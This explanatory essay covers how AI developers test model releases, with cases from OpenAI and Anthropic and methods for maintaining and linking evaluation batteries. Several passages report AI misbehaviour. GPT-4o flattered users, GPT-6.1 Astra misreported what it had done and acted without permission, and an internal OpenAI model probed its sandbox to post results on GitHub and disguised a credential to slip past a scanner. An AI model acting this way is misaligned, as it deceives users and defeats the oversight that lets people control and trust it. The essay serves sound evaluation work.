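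Even after a version has passed its safety checks, a small live test is easier to defend than an immediate release to everyone. In a product with 100 million users, a fault that harms 1 person in 10,000 would affect about 100 people in a test on 1% of users and 10,000 after a full release. Starting small helps only if the developer investigates serious complaints as they arrive and can withdraw the version quickly.

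## What happened when the methods disagreed about a release?

Releasing a model to a small group of users first limits the damage from a bad version, but someone still has to decide what to do when the tests disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three episodes in which they got this wrong. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's testers disagreed with its metrics. At Anthropic, the internal checks mostly looked fine, but users disagreed afterwards.

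### GPT-4o, April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew combined several changes to training, each of which had looked good on its own. One rewarded the model partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision to launch the update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version that employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its vibe check and said that HH felt off because it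 was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI launched HH anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users started complaining almost immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

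The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company's Model Behavior team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be true if nobody turned the discussion into a formal objection. The difference matters because a vague feeling is harder to check than a named fault, which can be tested in a few days. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

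The quick rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. An A/B test that compares a candidate with its predecessor can't reveal a fault that both share. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG was less annoying than HH, so fewer people complained, and OpenAI didn't replace GPT-4o as the default model until August.

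An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it couldn't tell how common such cases were. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, though its reporting can't establish how many of these crises the sycophantic versions caused.

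After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement OpenAI published before its full account, adds that the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

### Claude, August and September 2025

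Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a different kind of failure. Bugs in the software and servers that deliver the models to users made some answers worse, although the models had not changed.

The first bug appeared on August 5. It sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs, and at first it affected only 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

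Anthropic introduced two more bugs in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes discarded the most probable next word when a model was generating text. Anthropic had unknowingly suppressed this second bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, which engineers removed because they thought they had fixed the cause. The bug was very hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

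Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a release to a small group of users. None of these stopped the bugs. The benchmarks didn't show the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may notice the error message and correct it. It still passes the task, but the user has had to wait and watch it make the mistake.

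Even without these recoveries, the small share of affected requests would have made the fault hard to detect. If Sonnet 4 normally passed 70% of tasks and misrouted requests passed only 50%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall score by 0.16 points, and detecting that drop would take about 1.3 million trials of each version. At the 16% peak, the drop would be 3.2 points, and about 3,300 trials of each version would be enough. But the trials would also have to go through the same faulty routing as users' requests, and Anthropic was not continuously running its quality evaluations on its live systems.

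Users noticed the problem first, with some reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. Its privacy rules then slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing on September 4, a month after the bug appeared, and took until September 16 to extend it to its own platforms and Google's cloud service. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it decided to run quality checks continuously on live systems.

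### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints to three changes to the company's coding product. This time Anthropic could immediately confirm that the way it served its models was unaffected, perhaps because of the improvements it had made after the earlier bugs.

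On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's internal tests showed slightly less intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests were probably right, but Anthropic misjudged whether its users cared more about intelligence or speed. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

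The second change, on March 26, was meant to save time and money by deleting the model's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools in odd ways.

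The bug got through reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short tests did not trigger it. Staff were also using a somewhat different version of the product from the public one. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

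Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which change to examine, and the result doesn't show how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would also have flagged.

The last change was a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more detail, no more than 100 in the final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Engineers might have taken much longer to find the problem if earlier complaints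 had not already made them suspicious.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the best-known complaint, a widely shared analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The analysis found that from late February into early March, Claude had started reading less before it edited code, and linked this to a decline in the depth of the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis was probably misreading some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. Hidden reasoning could look like missing reasoning, but users can be wrong about a problem's cause and still be right that it exists. Nine days after Nolan's article, Anthropic confirmed that several changes had made the product worse.

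Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public, and that it would adopt a more gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence.

### Complaints and ordinary noise

The table lists all seven faults. The last column shows the number of days from the start of the release to the reversal or first full fix.

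| Fault | Checks that missed it | What exposed it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Offline evaluations, A/B test | Some expert testers, then users | 5 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Benchmarks, spot checks, small release | User reports | 30 |
| Stray characters | Benchmarks, spot checks, small release | Investigation after user reports | 8 |
| Discarded words | Benchmarks, spot checks, small release | Investigation and user reports | 10 to 18, depending on the model |
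| Lower default effort | None, but Anthropic misjudged the tradeoff | User reports | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | Code review, automated tests, staff use | User reports | 15 |
| Limit on words | Narrower set of evaluations, internal testing | Broader set of evaluations | 4 |

Every method failed at least once. Expert testers did best, but they had only one real chance, and OpenAI overruled them. Users helped expose nearly all the faults, but this overstates how well they did, because these faults had already got past everything else. The table can't include faults that tests caught before release or that nobody has noticed.

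Users were also slow to reveal problems, except with GPT-4o, whose flattery was obvious to anyone who used the app. If a product normally gets 1,000 complaints a day, and a misrouted request is five times as likely as a normal one to produce a complaint, misrouting 0.8% of requests would add 32 complaints a day. That is about the same as the random variation in the total (the square root of 1,000 is about 32). Misrouting 16% would add 640, which would be easy to notice. Anthropic did see a jump in complaints on August 29, but didn't immediately connect it with a traffic change that looked routine.

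Overlapping faults made the complaints harder to interpret. In both Anthropic episodes, different groups of users had different problems at different times, so the reports seemed to describe a general decline. Reports are easier to interpret if they identify the exact version and machine involved. OpenAI added this to Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025.

### The cost of a false alarm

OpenAI made that change during an investigation that shows how much work it can take to act on user complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that more and more users were saying Codex had become worse around the launch of a new model in September. OpenAI's own use of Codex and its main product metrics showed no sign of this, but the company still assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full-time for a week. Its staff sorted through more than 100 reports a day, removed over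 60 optional software settings to narrow down the possible causes, and reviewed more than 100 code changes in one part of the system.

They found several small faults but no single large one. The small faults included slightly worse performance on some older machines and a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also declined when Codex summarized a long conversation several times to make room for more. People were using this feature more often, so some really were getting worse results even though the model had not changed.

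The investigation also missed a fault in a security measure released on October 1. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the Codex user johnzfitch, the measure removed settings that some programs need to find their software libraries. Programs that Codex ran on the affected computers kept running but fell back on much slower methods. In one test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7. In January 2026, johnzfitch reported the cause, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the release.

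OpenAI had compared every version of Codex from 0.40 onward, and the fault first appeared in 0.43. The comparison probably missed it because the test computers didn't depend on the missing settings. The fault can't explain the complaints from September, because it didn't exist yet. But it shows that a finding of "no large fault" can be true for the average user even when a small group has a serious problem.

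Finding several real bugs is well worth a week of engineers' time. But a popular product always has some users who think it is getting worse, and a company that investigated every wave of complaints this way would soon have little engineering time left for other work.

### Weighing an objection against good scores

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to check before the GPT-4o launch, and argues that having so many makes it easy to assume they cover everything important. Researchers also build their careers on improving scores, and a tester who senses that a model is strange may start to doubt that feeling.

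Counting the results for and against a launch is a poor way to weigh them. A better way is to ask how likely each result would be if the suspected fault were real. Suppose 5% of candidates have a serious fault in personality, and experts say that something feels off about 60% of these and 10% of the sound ones. After an objection, the chance of a real fault is 24%:

0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

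About three in four objections would then be false alarms. Blocking the launch would still be worth it if releasing a faulty version did more than about three times as much harm as delaying a sound one, which seems likely for a minor update to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

A good A/B result should reduce the concern only if a faulty version is less likely to produce it than a sound one. Suppose 80% of sound versions win their A/B tests. If users dislike the fault, perhaps only 30% of faulty versions win, and a win lowers the chance of a fault from 24% to 11%. But Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer flattery. If 90% of flattering versions win, a win raises the chance slightly, to 26%. OpenAI treated its A/B result as a reason to discount the testers' concern, but the result was no reassurance about this fault. Neither were the offline evaluations, which contained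 no test for sycophancy.

The same reasoning can also count against the staff's judgment. Anthropic's employees preferred a version of Mythos 5 that had less training in respecting boundaries. That version may have interrupted them less often, so the fault could have made it more pleasant to work with. Their approval was weak evidence of safety for much the same reason that users' approval was in OpenAI's case.

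Companies can also set a rule in advance for handling disagreements. Suppose a developer has three layers of testing, each of which misses 20% of faulty versions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, independently of the others. The table shows the results of three possible rules.

| Block the launch if | Faulty versions released | Sound versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer objects | 0.8% | 27.1% |
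| At least two object | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three object | 48.8% | 0.1% |

In April 2025, OpenAI acted much as it would have under a majority rule, with two kinds of evidence favorable and one unfavorable. Its later promise is closer to letting any one kind of evidence block a launch. That catches far more faults, but it would also delay more than a quarter of good versions, and managers who see many false alarms may start to ignore them. A sensible compromise is to investigate briefly whenever there is a single objection. The testers describe the fault as precisely as they can, someone tests for it, and the launch goes ahead only if the new test doesn't find it.

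### Launches stopped since the promise

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. The clearest case came in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

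This partly fulfils the promise, but the decision didn't rest on testers' impressions alone, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests. OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress in 2025, but in 2026 poor results on such tests helped stop a release.

In July 2026, OpenAI described an incident closer to the situation the promise was meant for. Staff were trying out a model built to work alone for long periods, which had passed the company's existing evaluations. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, although the task's public instructions were to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces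 and reassembled them later.

OpenAI suspended staff access because of a few incidents like these, without waiting for a score to fall. It then replayed some of the situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and restored limited access. The incidents were specific, recorded violations, which made them much easier to act on than a feeling that the tone was slightly off. The suspension also affected only employees, so it was far less disruptive than cancelling a public launch. The following month, OpenAI paused some of its work on its Astra model but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

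None of these decisions shows that OpenAI would reject a version because experts had a bad feeling about it if users clearly preferred it, though it may have done so privately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) notes that the company confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. A minor update that never launched would attract much less attention.

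Commercial pressure on such decisions is strong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, five months after the promise, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, which gives a manager a reason to believe the A/B test.

### Do layers of testing add up?

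If three methods each miss 20% of failures independently, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Much of the confidence in using several methods rests on this figure, but it doesn't hold if some failures are invisible to all of them.

Suppose one failure in ten is invisible to every layer. Each layer still misses 20% of all failures, so it must miss about 11% of the visible ones. All three miss a visible failure only about 0.14% of the time, but they always miss the invisible ones:

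0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 10.1%

The combined miss rate is more than twelve times the estimate that assumes the layers miss failures independently, even though each layer looks exactly as good as before when tested separately. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would lower the combined rate only to 10.0%. Adding a test that caught half of the failures in that blind spot and nothing else would lower it to about 5%, although that test would look almost useless by itself because it would miss 95% of all failures.

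Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule for ordinary software. Every fault has some chance of escaping method A and some chance of escaping method B. For a randomly chosen fault,

P(both miss it) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both methods, and the methods together then miss more faults than multiplying their miss rates suggests. It is negative if each method is good at finding what the other misses. Using one method twice can never do better than the multiplication suggests, because a fault that escaped the first time is probably hard for that method.

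Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling programs. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs, then had 27 students look for them by reading the code and 36 by running tests. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, while another was missed by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. Littlewood and colleagues used these results to calculate how many faults would remain after two rounds of work.

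| Two rounds of work | Faults remaining | If the rounds were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code twice | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Testing twice | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Combining the methods worked better than using either alone, though reading was the better single method. The combination even did slightly better than it would have if the two methods found faults independently, but that advantage came entirely from one of the two programs. On the other program, it did very slightly worse than independence would predict. Sixteen faults are also a small sample. More importantly, the researchers chose faults that people had already found in real projects and that either method could in principle detect. The experiment therefore supports using different methods to find known kinds of fault, but it included no faults that neither method could detect.

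OpenAI's layers of testing in April 2025 were less independent than they seemed. The company trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge it in the A/B test. If the model had learned in training to win approval by flattering people, the A/B test was almost certain to favor it. The expert testers judged the model by OpenAI's written principles instead, which may be why they were the ones who noticed a problem. OpenAI launched the model anyway. If managers overrule half of a layer's correct objections, a layer that misses 20% of faults effectively misses 60%, and the chance that a fault gets past all three layers, assuming they are independent, rises from 0.8% to 2.4%.

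The deleted-reasoning bug in Claude Code got past at least six kinds of check. Anthropic's account suggests they missed it because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and because other changes to the product hid it from the engineers looking for it. Bad luck is a less simple explanation. If each check had independently had a 20% chance of missing the bug, all six would have missed it about once in 15,600 times, which could happen to a company that makes thousands of changes. A seventh check on a fresh session would have missed the bug too, but an automated test that left a session idle for more than an hour and then asked the model why it had made its last edit would have had a good chance of finding it.

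## What happens to the battery when a new test is added?

Anthropic could easily add a test for the deleted-reasoning bug now that its engineers know what triggers it. After each of the three release failures in the last section, the developer extended its testing, though the new tests run at different times.

| Release failure | Testing added afterwards | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Tests for sycophancy | Before a launch |
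| Claude, August and September 2025 | More sensitive quality evaluations | Continuously, on live systems |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | A broad set of existing evaluations | On every change to the system prompt |

A battery run only when a new model is ready would miss the second and third failures again, because in both cases the models had stayed the same. So a developer has to decide when to run each test as well as what to put in it. It also has to decide whether to run the new test on older models, because without their results it can't tell whether a new model is any better.

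### From a complaint to a test

Suppose OpenAI wanted to turn the "soggy cereal cafe" complaint into a permanent test. An engineer would start by sending the same message, after the same earlier conversation, to the version that gave the flattering answer, and would repeat this many times because answers vary. If that version praises the idea in 40 of 50 attempts and an older version does so in 10 of 50, the engineer has confirmed the complaint and can compare later versions with both rates.

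Next, the test needs more cases. Developers can pass a one-message test by fixing the model's answer to that message, so the set should include other bad business plans, weak poems and risky decisions. It also needs ideas that deserve praise, or a model that criticized everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic had this problem when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times. Its team wrote questions that call for a search, such as one about the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the test.

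Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would agree on whether an answer passes. If two people can't agree on whether a reply about the cafe is flattering or just friendly, the engineer should rewrite the case or drop it.

Then people have to check the judge model. How often it agrees with them can be misleading. If people consider 10 of 100 replies flattering, a judge that labels none of them flattering will still agree with people on 90. Better measures are how many of the flattering replies the judge catches and how many of the others it wrongly flags.

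Suppose it catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%. If 10% of a model's replies are flattering, the judge will report 12.5%. If the next version cuts the true rate to 2%, the judge will report 6.5%, so a fivefold improvement will look like a twofold one. The engineer can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − wrongly flagged) / (caught − wrongly flagged) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

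The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on both models, so people need to check a sample of replies from each new model, although a small sample may be enough.

Before relying on the test, the engineer should run it on the version that caused the complaint. If that version passes, the test doesn't measure the problem. The engineer also needs a version without the fault for comparison. If the previous version shares the fault, as it did with GPT-4o, the new model has to meet a fixed limit instead of matching that version.

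Once a fixed model passes reliably, the cases can join the regression tests, but they still need maintenance. For example, each trial has to start from a clean environment, because Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading about earlier trials in the files' version history. A dedicated team at the company now owns the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks.

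### What to rerun and what to regrade

A battery's results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. With 6 models and 40 tests, the table has 240 cells. Adding 5 tests creates 30 empty cells, and the developer has to fill them before it can compare the models on the whole battery.

Leaving older models' scores on the new tests blank can make a newer model look worse when it isn't. Suppose an older model averages 80% on the first 40 tests, and a newer model of the same ability averages 80% on those and 20% on the 5 new ones. The newer model's average over all 45 tests is 73.3%, compared with the older model's 80% over 40.

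The table shows what different changes require once there are 6 models and 45 tests.

| Change | Tests to run again | Results to regrade |
|---|---|---|
| Add a seventh model | 45 | 0 |
| Reword the prompt of one test | 6 | 0 |
| Correct the answer key of one test | 0 | 6 |
| Replace a judge model that all 45 tests share | 0 | 270 |
| Give the agent a new tool in 20 tests | 120 | 0 |

A developer can generally regrade stored transcripts if a change affects only the scoring, but has to run the test again if the change affects anything the model saw or could do, including its instructions, tools, time limit or the simulated user. Regrading also requires complete records. If a test checks whether a refund reached the database and the developer saved only the conversation, a new grader cannot check the refund.

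Running a test again can be a lot of work. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing one model takes about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task. The process takes at least one to two weeks in practice, rather than the theoretical one day, because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review any run in which the model may have cheated.

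Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes three kinds of change to BenchCAD, a benchmark that shows a model pictures of a mechanical part and asks for code that reproduces it. Anthropic corrected a typo in the standard prompt that had swapped all four camera positions. This changed what the model saw, so old answers were no longer comparable. It also left out 26 of the 17,900 parts because their reference code didn't work, a change that only requires recalculating the average. Finally, it changed the grader, which had been rejecting some correct shapes from models such as GPT-5.5 because their code returned them in a different format. That change only requires regrading saved answers.

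The card originally described the grading change as if it applied to the published scores. Anthropic corrected this on June 25, 16 days after publication, because the runs behind the scores had used the old grader. The company expects the effect to be negligible, and it probably is for comparisons between Claude models. It could matter more in a comparison with GPT-5.5, whose answers had prompted the change. A developer can prevent this kind of mistake by storing the prompt, data and grader versions with every score and generating the system card's description from those records.

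### Retesting older models

In the same card, Anthropic reports rerunning tests on older models after changing the tests. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find a button or menu in a screenshot. The image size given in the prompt didn't match the actual file, which sometimes confused Mythos 5. Anthropic corrected the prompt and retested all the earlier models in its comparison.

For OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer, the company fixed a bug in the zoom tool and let the model write up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) per turn instead of 16,000. When it reran Mythos Preview with these changes, it found that it had been underreporting that model's ability. Comparing Mythos 5's new score of 85.0% with the older model's published score would have overstated the improvement, because part of the difference came from these changes.

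Anthropic's automated behavioral audit has changed even more. It had about 1,150 scenarios in April, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, 1,450 in June and 2,100 in September. Anthropic used two models as judges in April but only Mythos Preview in June. Scores from the April and June cards therefore come from different tests. In June, Anthropic ran the older models through the new scenarios, with about 2,900 sessions for each model, so the comparisons within that card are fair. The July card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 likewise compares its audit scores with those of three earlier models. Comparisons within one card are a more reliable way to see how Claude has changed than a trend assembled from several cards.

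Changing the investigator model can also affect an audit. In June, two investigator models each ran every scenario. Anthropic found no case in which a model did significantly better with one investigator and significantly worse with the other. This is a fairly weak check, because it would miss a difference that was significant with one investigator and disappeared with the other.

Another option is to run the old and new tests side by side for one release, as Anthropic did with its finance tests. The old test had 53 tasks, and a stricter grader made its scores incomparable with those in earlier cards, so Anthropic also reported new scores for three earlier models. On the old test, Fable 5 scored 70.0% and Mythos Preview 70.9%. The new test has 294 tasks, and a judge model compares two models' work on the same task. It rated Fable 5's work better than Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. If Anthropic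 had reported only the new test, readers might have assumed that the old one would also have shown Fable 5 clearly ahead. The old test may have been too small to detect the lead, or the new tasks may suit Fable 5 better.

An old model can't be run on a new test once it is no longer available. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks but gave new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Of the rest, some had been withdrawn, and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Very old models such as GPT-2 would also have needed different software to use tools. METR ran the new tasks on two models before their developers withdrew them, which is the best solution when there is enough warning. A developer that retires its own model can keep a working copy for testing.

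Otherwise, a third model can link the two batteries. Suppose model A took only the old battery, model C took only the new one, and model B took both. If B beat A by 10 points on the old battery and C beat B by 6 on the new one, C is probably well ahead of A. But if each comparison has a standard error of 2 points, the combined one has a standard error of 2.8. A point may also represent a different amount of improvement on each battery, because raising a score from 90% to 96% is usually harder than raising it from 50% to 56%.

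### Linking scores through shared items

Item-response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who took different papers, deals with the problem of unequal points. It gives each model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty *b*. The probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes the item half the time. The number *a* measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones.

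Suppose *a* is 1 for every item. An old model took only easy items, with difficulty 0, and passed 73%, which puts its ability at 1. A new model took only hard items, with difficulty 2, and passed 50%, which puts its ability at 2. The new model is stronger despite its lower score, since the old one would have passed only 27% of the hard items.

This works only if both sets of difficulties are on the same scale. The formula doesn't set the scale's zero point, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. An evaluator who analyses two versions of a battery separately will therefore get two scales with different zero points, but can connect them using the items that appear in both versions. If the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.3 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one, the evaluator adds 0.8 to everything on the new scale. The evaluator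 may also need to stretch or shrink the new scale if its units differ from the old one's.

The difficulty of the shared items must not have changed. If the answers to some of them have appeared online, those items have become easier for newer models only, and the link will be wrong. Evaluators should compare how much each item's difficulty has shifted and remove any that shifted much more than the others.

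Anthropic's new finance test uses a related formula, the Bradley–Terry model described earlier for LMArena. It sets Claude Sonnet 4.6's score at 1,000 points, which puts Fable 5 at 1,374. Under the formula, a 374-point gap means the judge should prefer Fable 5's work about 90% of the time, which matches the observed rate. Anthropic plans to keep Sonnet 4.6 at 1,000 as it adds tasks, but if the new tasks are much longer, the gap between the two models could grow even if neither model changes.

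The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses an item-response formula that treats each benchmark as an item, so results from models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. A new benchmark can be added before every model has been tested on it. Adding one may slightly shift the estimates for older models, because each new result also affects the estimated difficulty of the other benchmarks.

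Even a well-linked scale only ranks models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon with new tasks

METR uses human working time as its scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits the curve

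P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the item-response formula with human time in place of difficulty. In principle, METR can add a task without shared items as long as it knows how long people need.

The January 2026 update tested how well this works. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The table shows the horizons, in minutes, of six models before and after the update.

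| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

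Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Replacing a few tasks with others of the same length can therefore change a model's score. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new set that take at least eight hours, and the rest of those times are estimates.

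METR had changed its testing software at the same time, which could have caused some of the shifts. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two models did significantly better with the old software, but the software's effect on the time horizons was small compared with the effects of the tasks and chance.

METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023 and combined them with the new ones. The trend since 2019 still showed a doubling about every 196 days. The three oldest models had the same estimates in both calculations, which made the two trends more likely to agree.

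In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used item-response theory to estimate the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a trend line through time horizons shows the two increases as equal because both are tenfold.

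The analysis can matter as much as the tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's post that month on its modelling assumptions. METR recalculated the horizons from stored results, without new runs.

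### Two hundred tests and ten false alarms

A larger battery produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 200 tests on a model that hasn't changed and uses the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about 10 statistically significant changes. About half will look like declines. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is about 1 in 30,000.

Batteries of this size exist. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, according to METR's September 2026 evaluation.

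The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. But to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real change, each test would need about 2.6 times as many trials. A developer that kept the same number of trials would miss many real declines.

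The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their share of the flagged results. The developer sorts the 200 p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its position / 200, and flags that result and all those before it. The cutoff for the tenth p-value, for example, is 0.0025. If the tests are independent, no more than about 5% of the flagged results will be false on average.

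A third possibility is to repeat only the tests that raised an alarm. On average, only about 0.5 of the 10 false alarms would be significant again. However, a real decline with an 80% chance of being detected each time has only a 64% chance of being detected twice. The repeat has to use new runs, since regrading the same transcripts would reproduce the chance variation that caused the first alarm.

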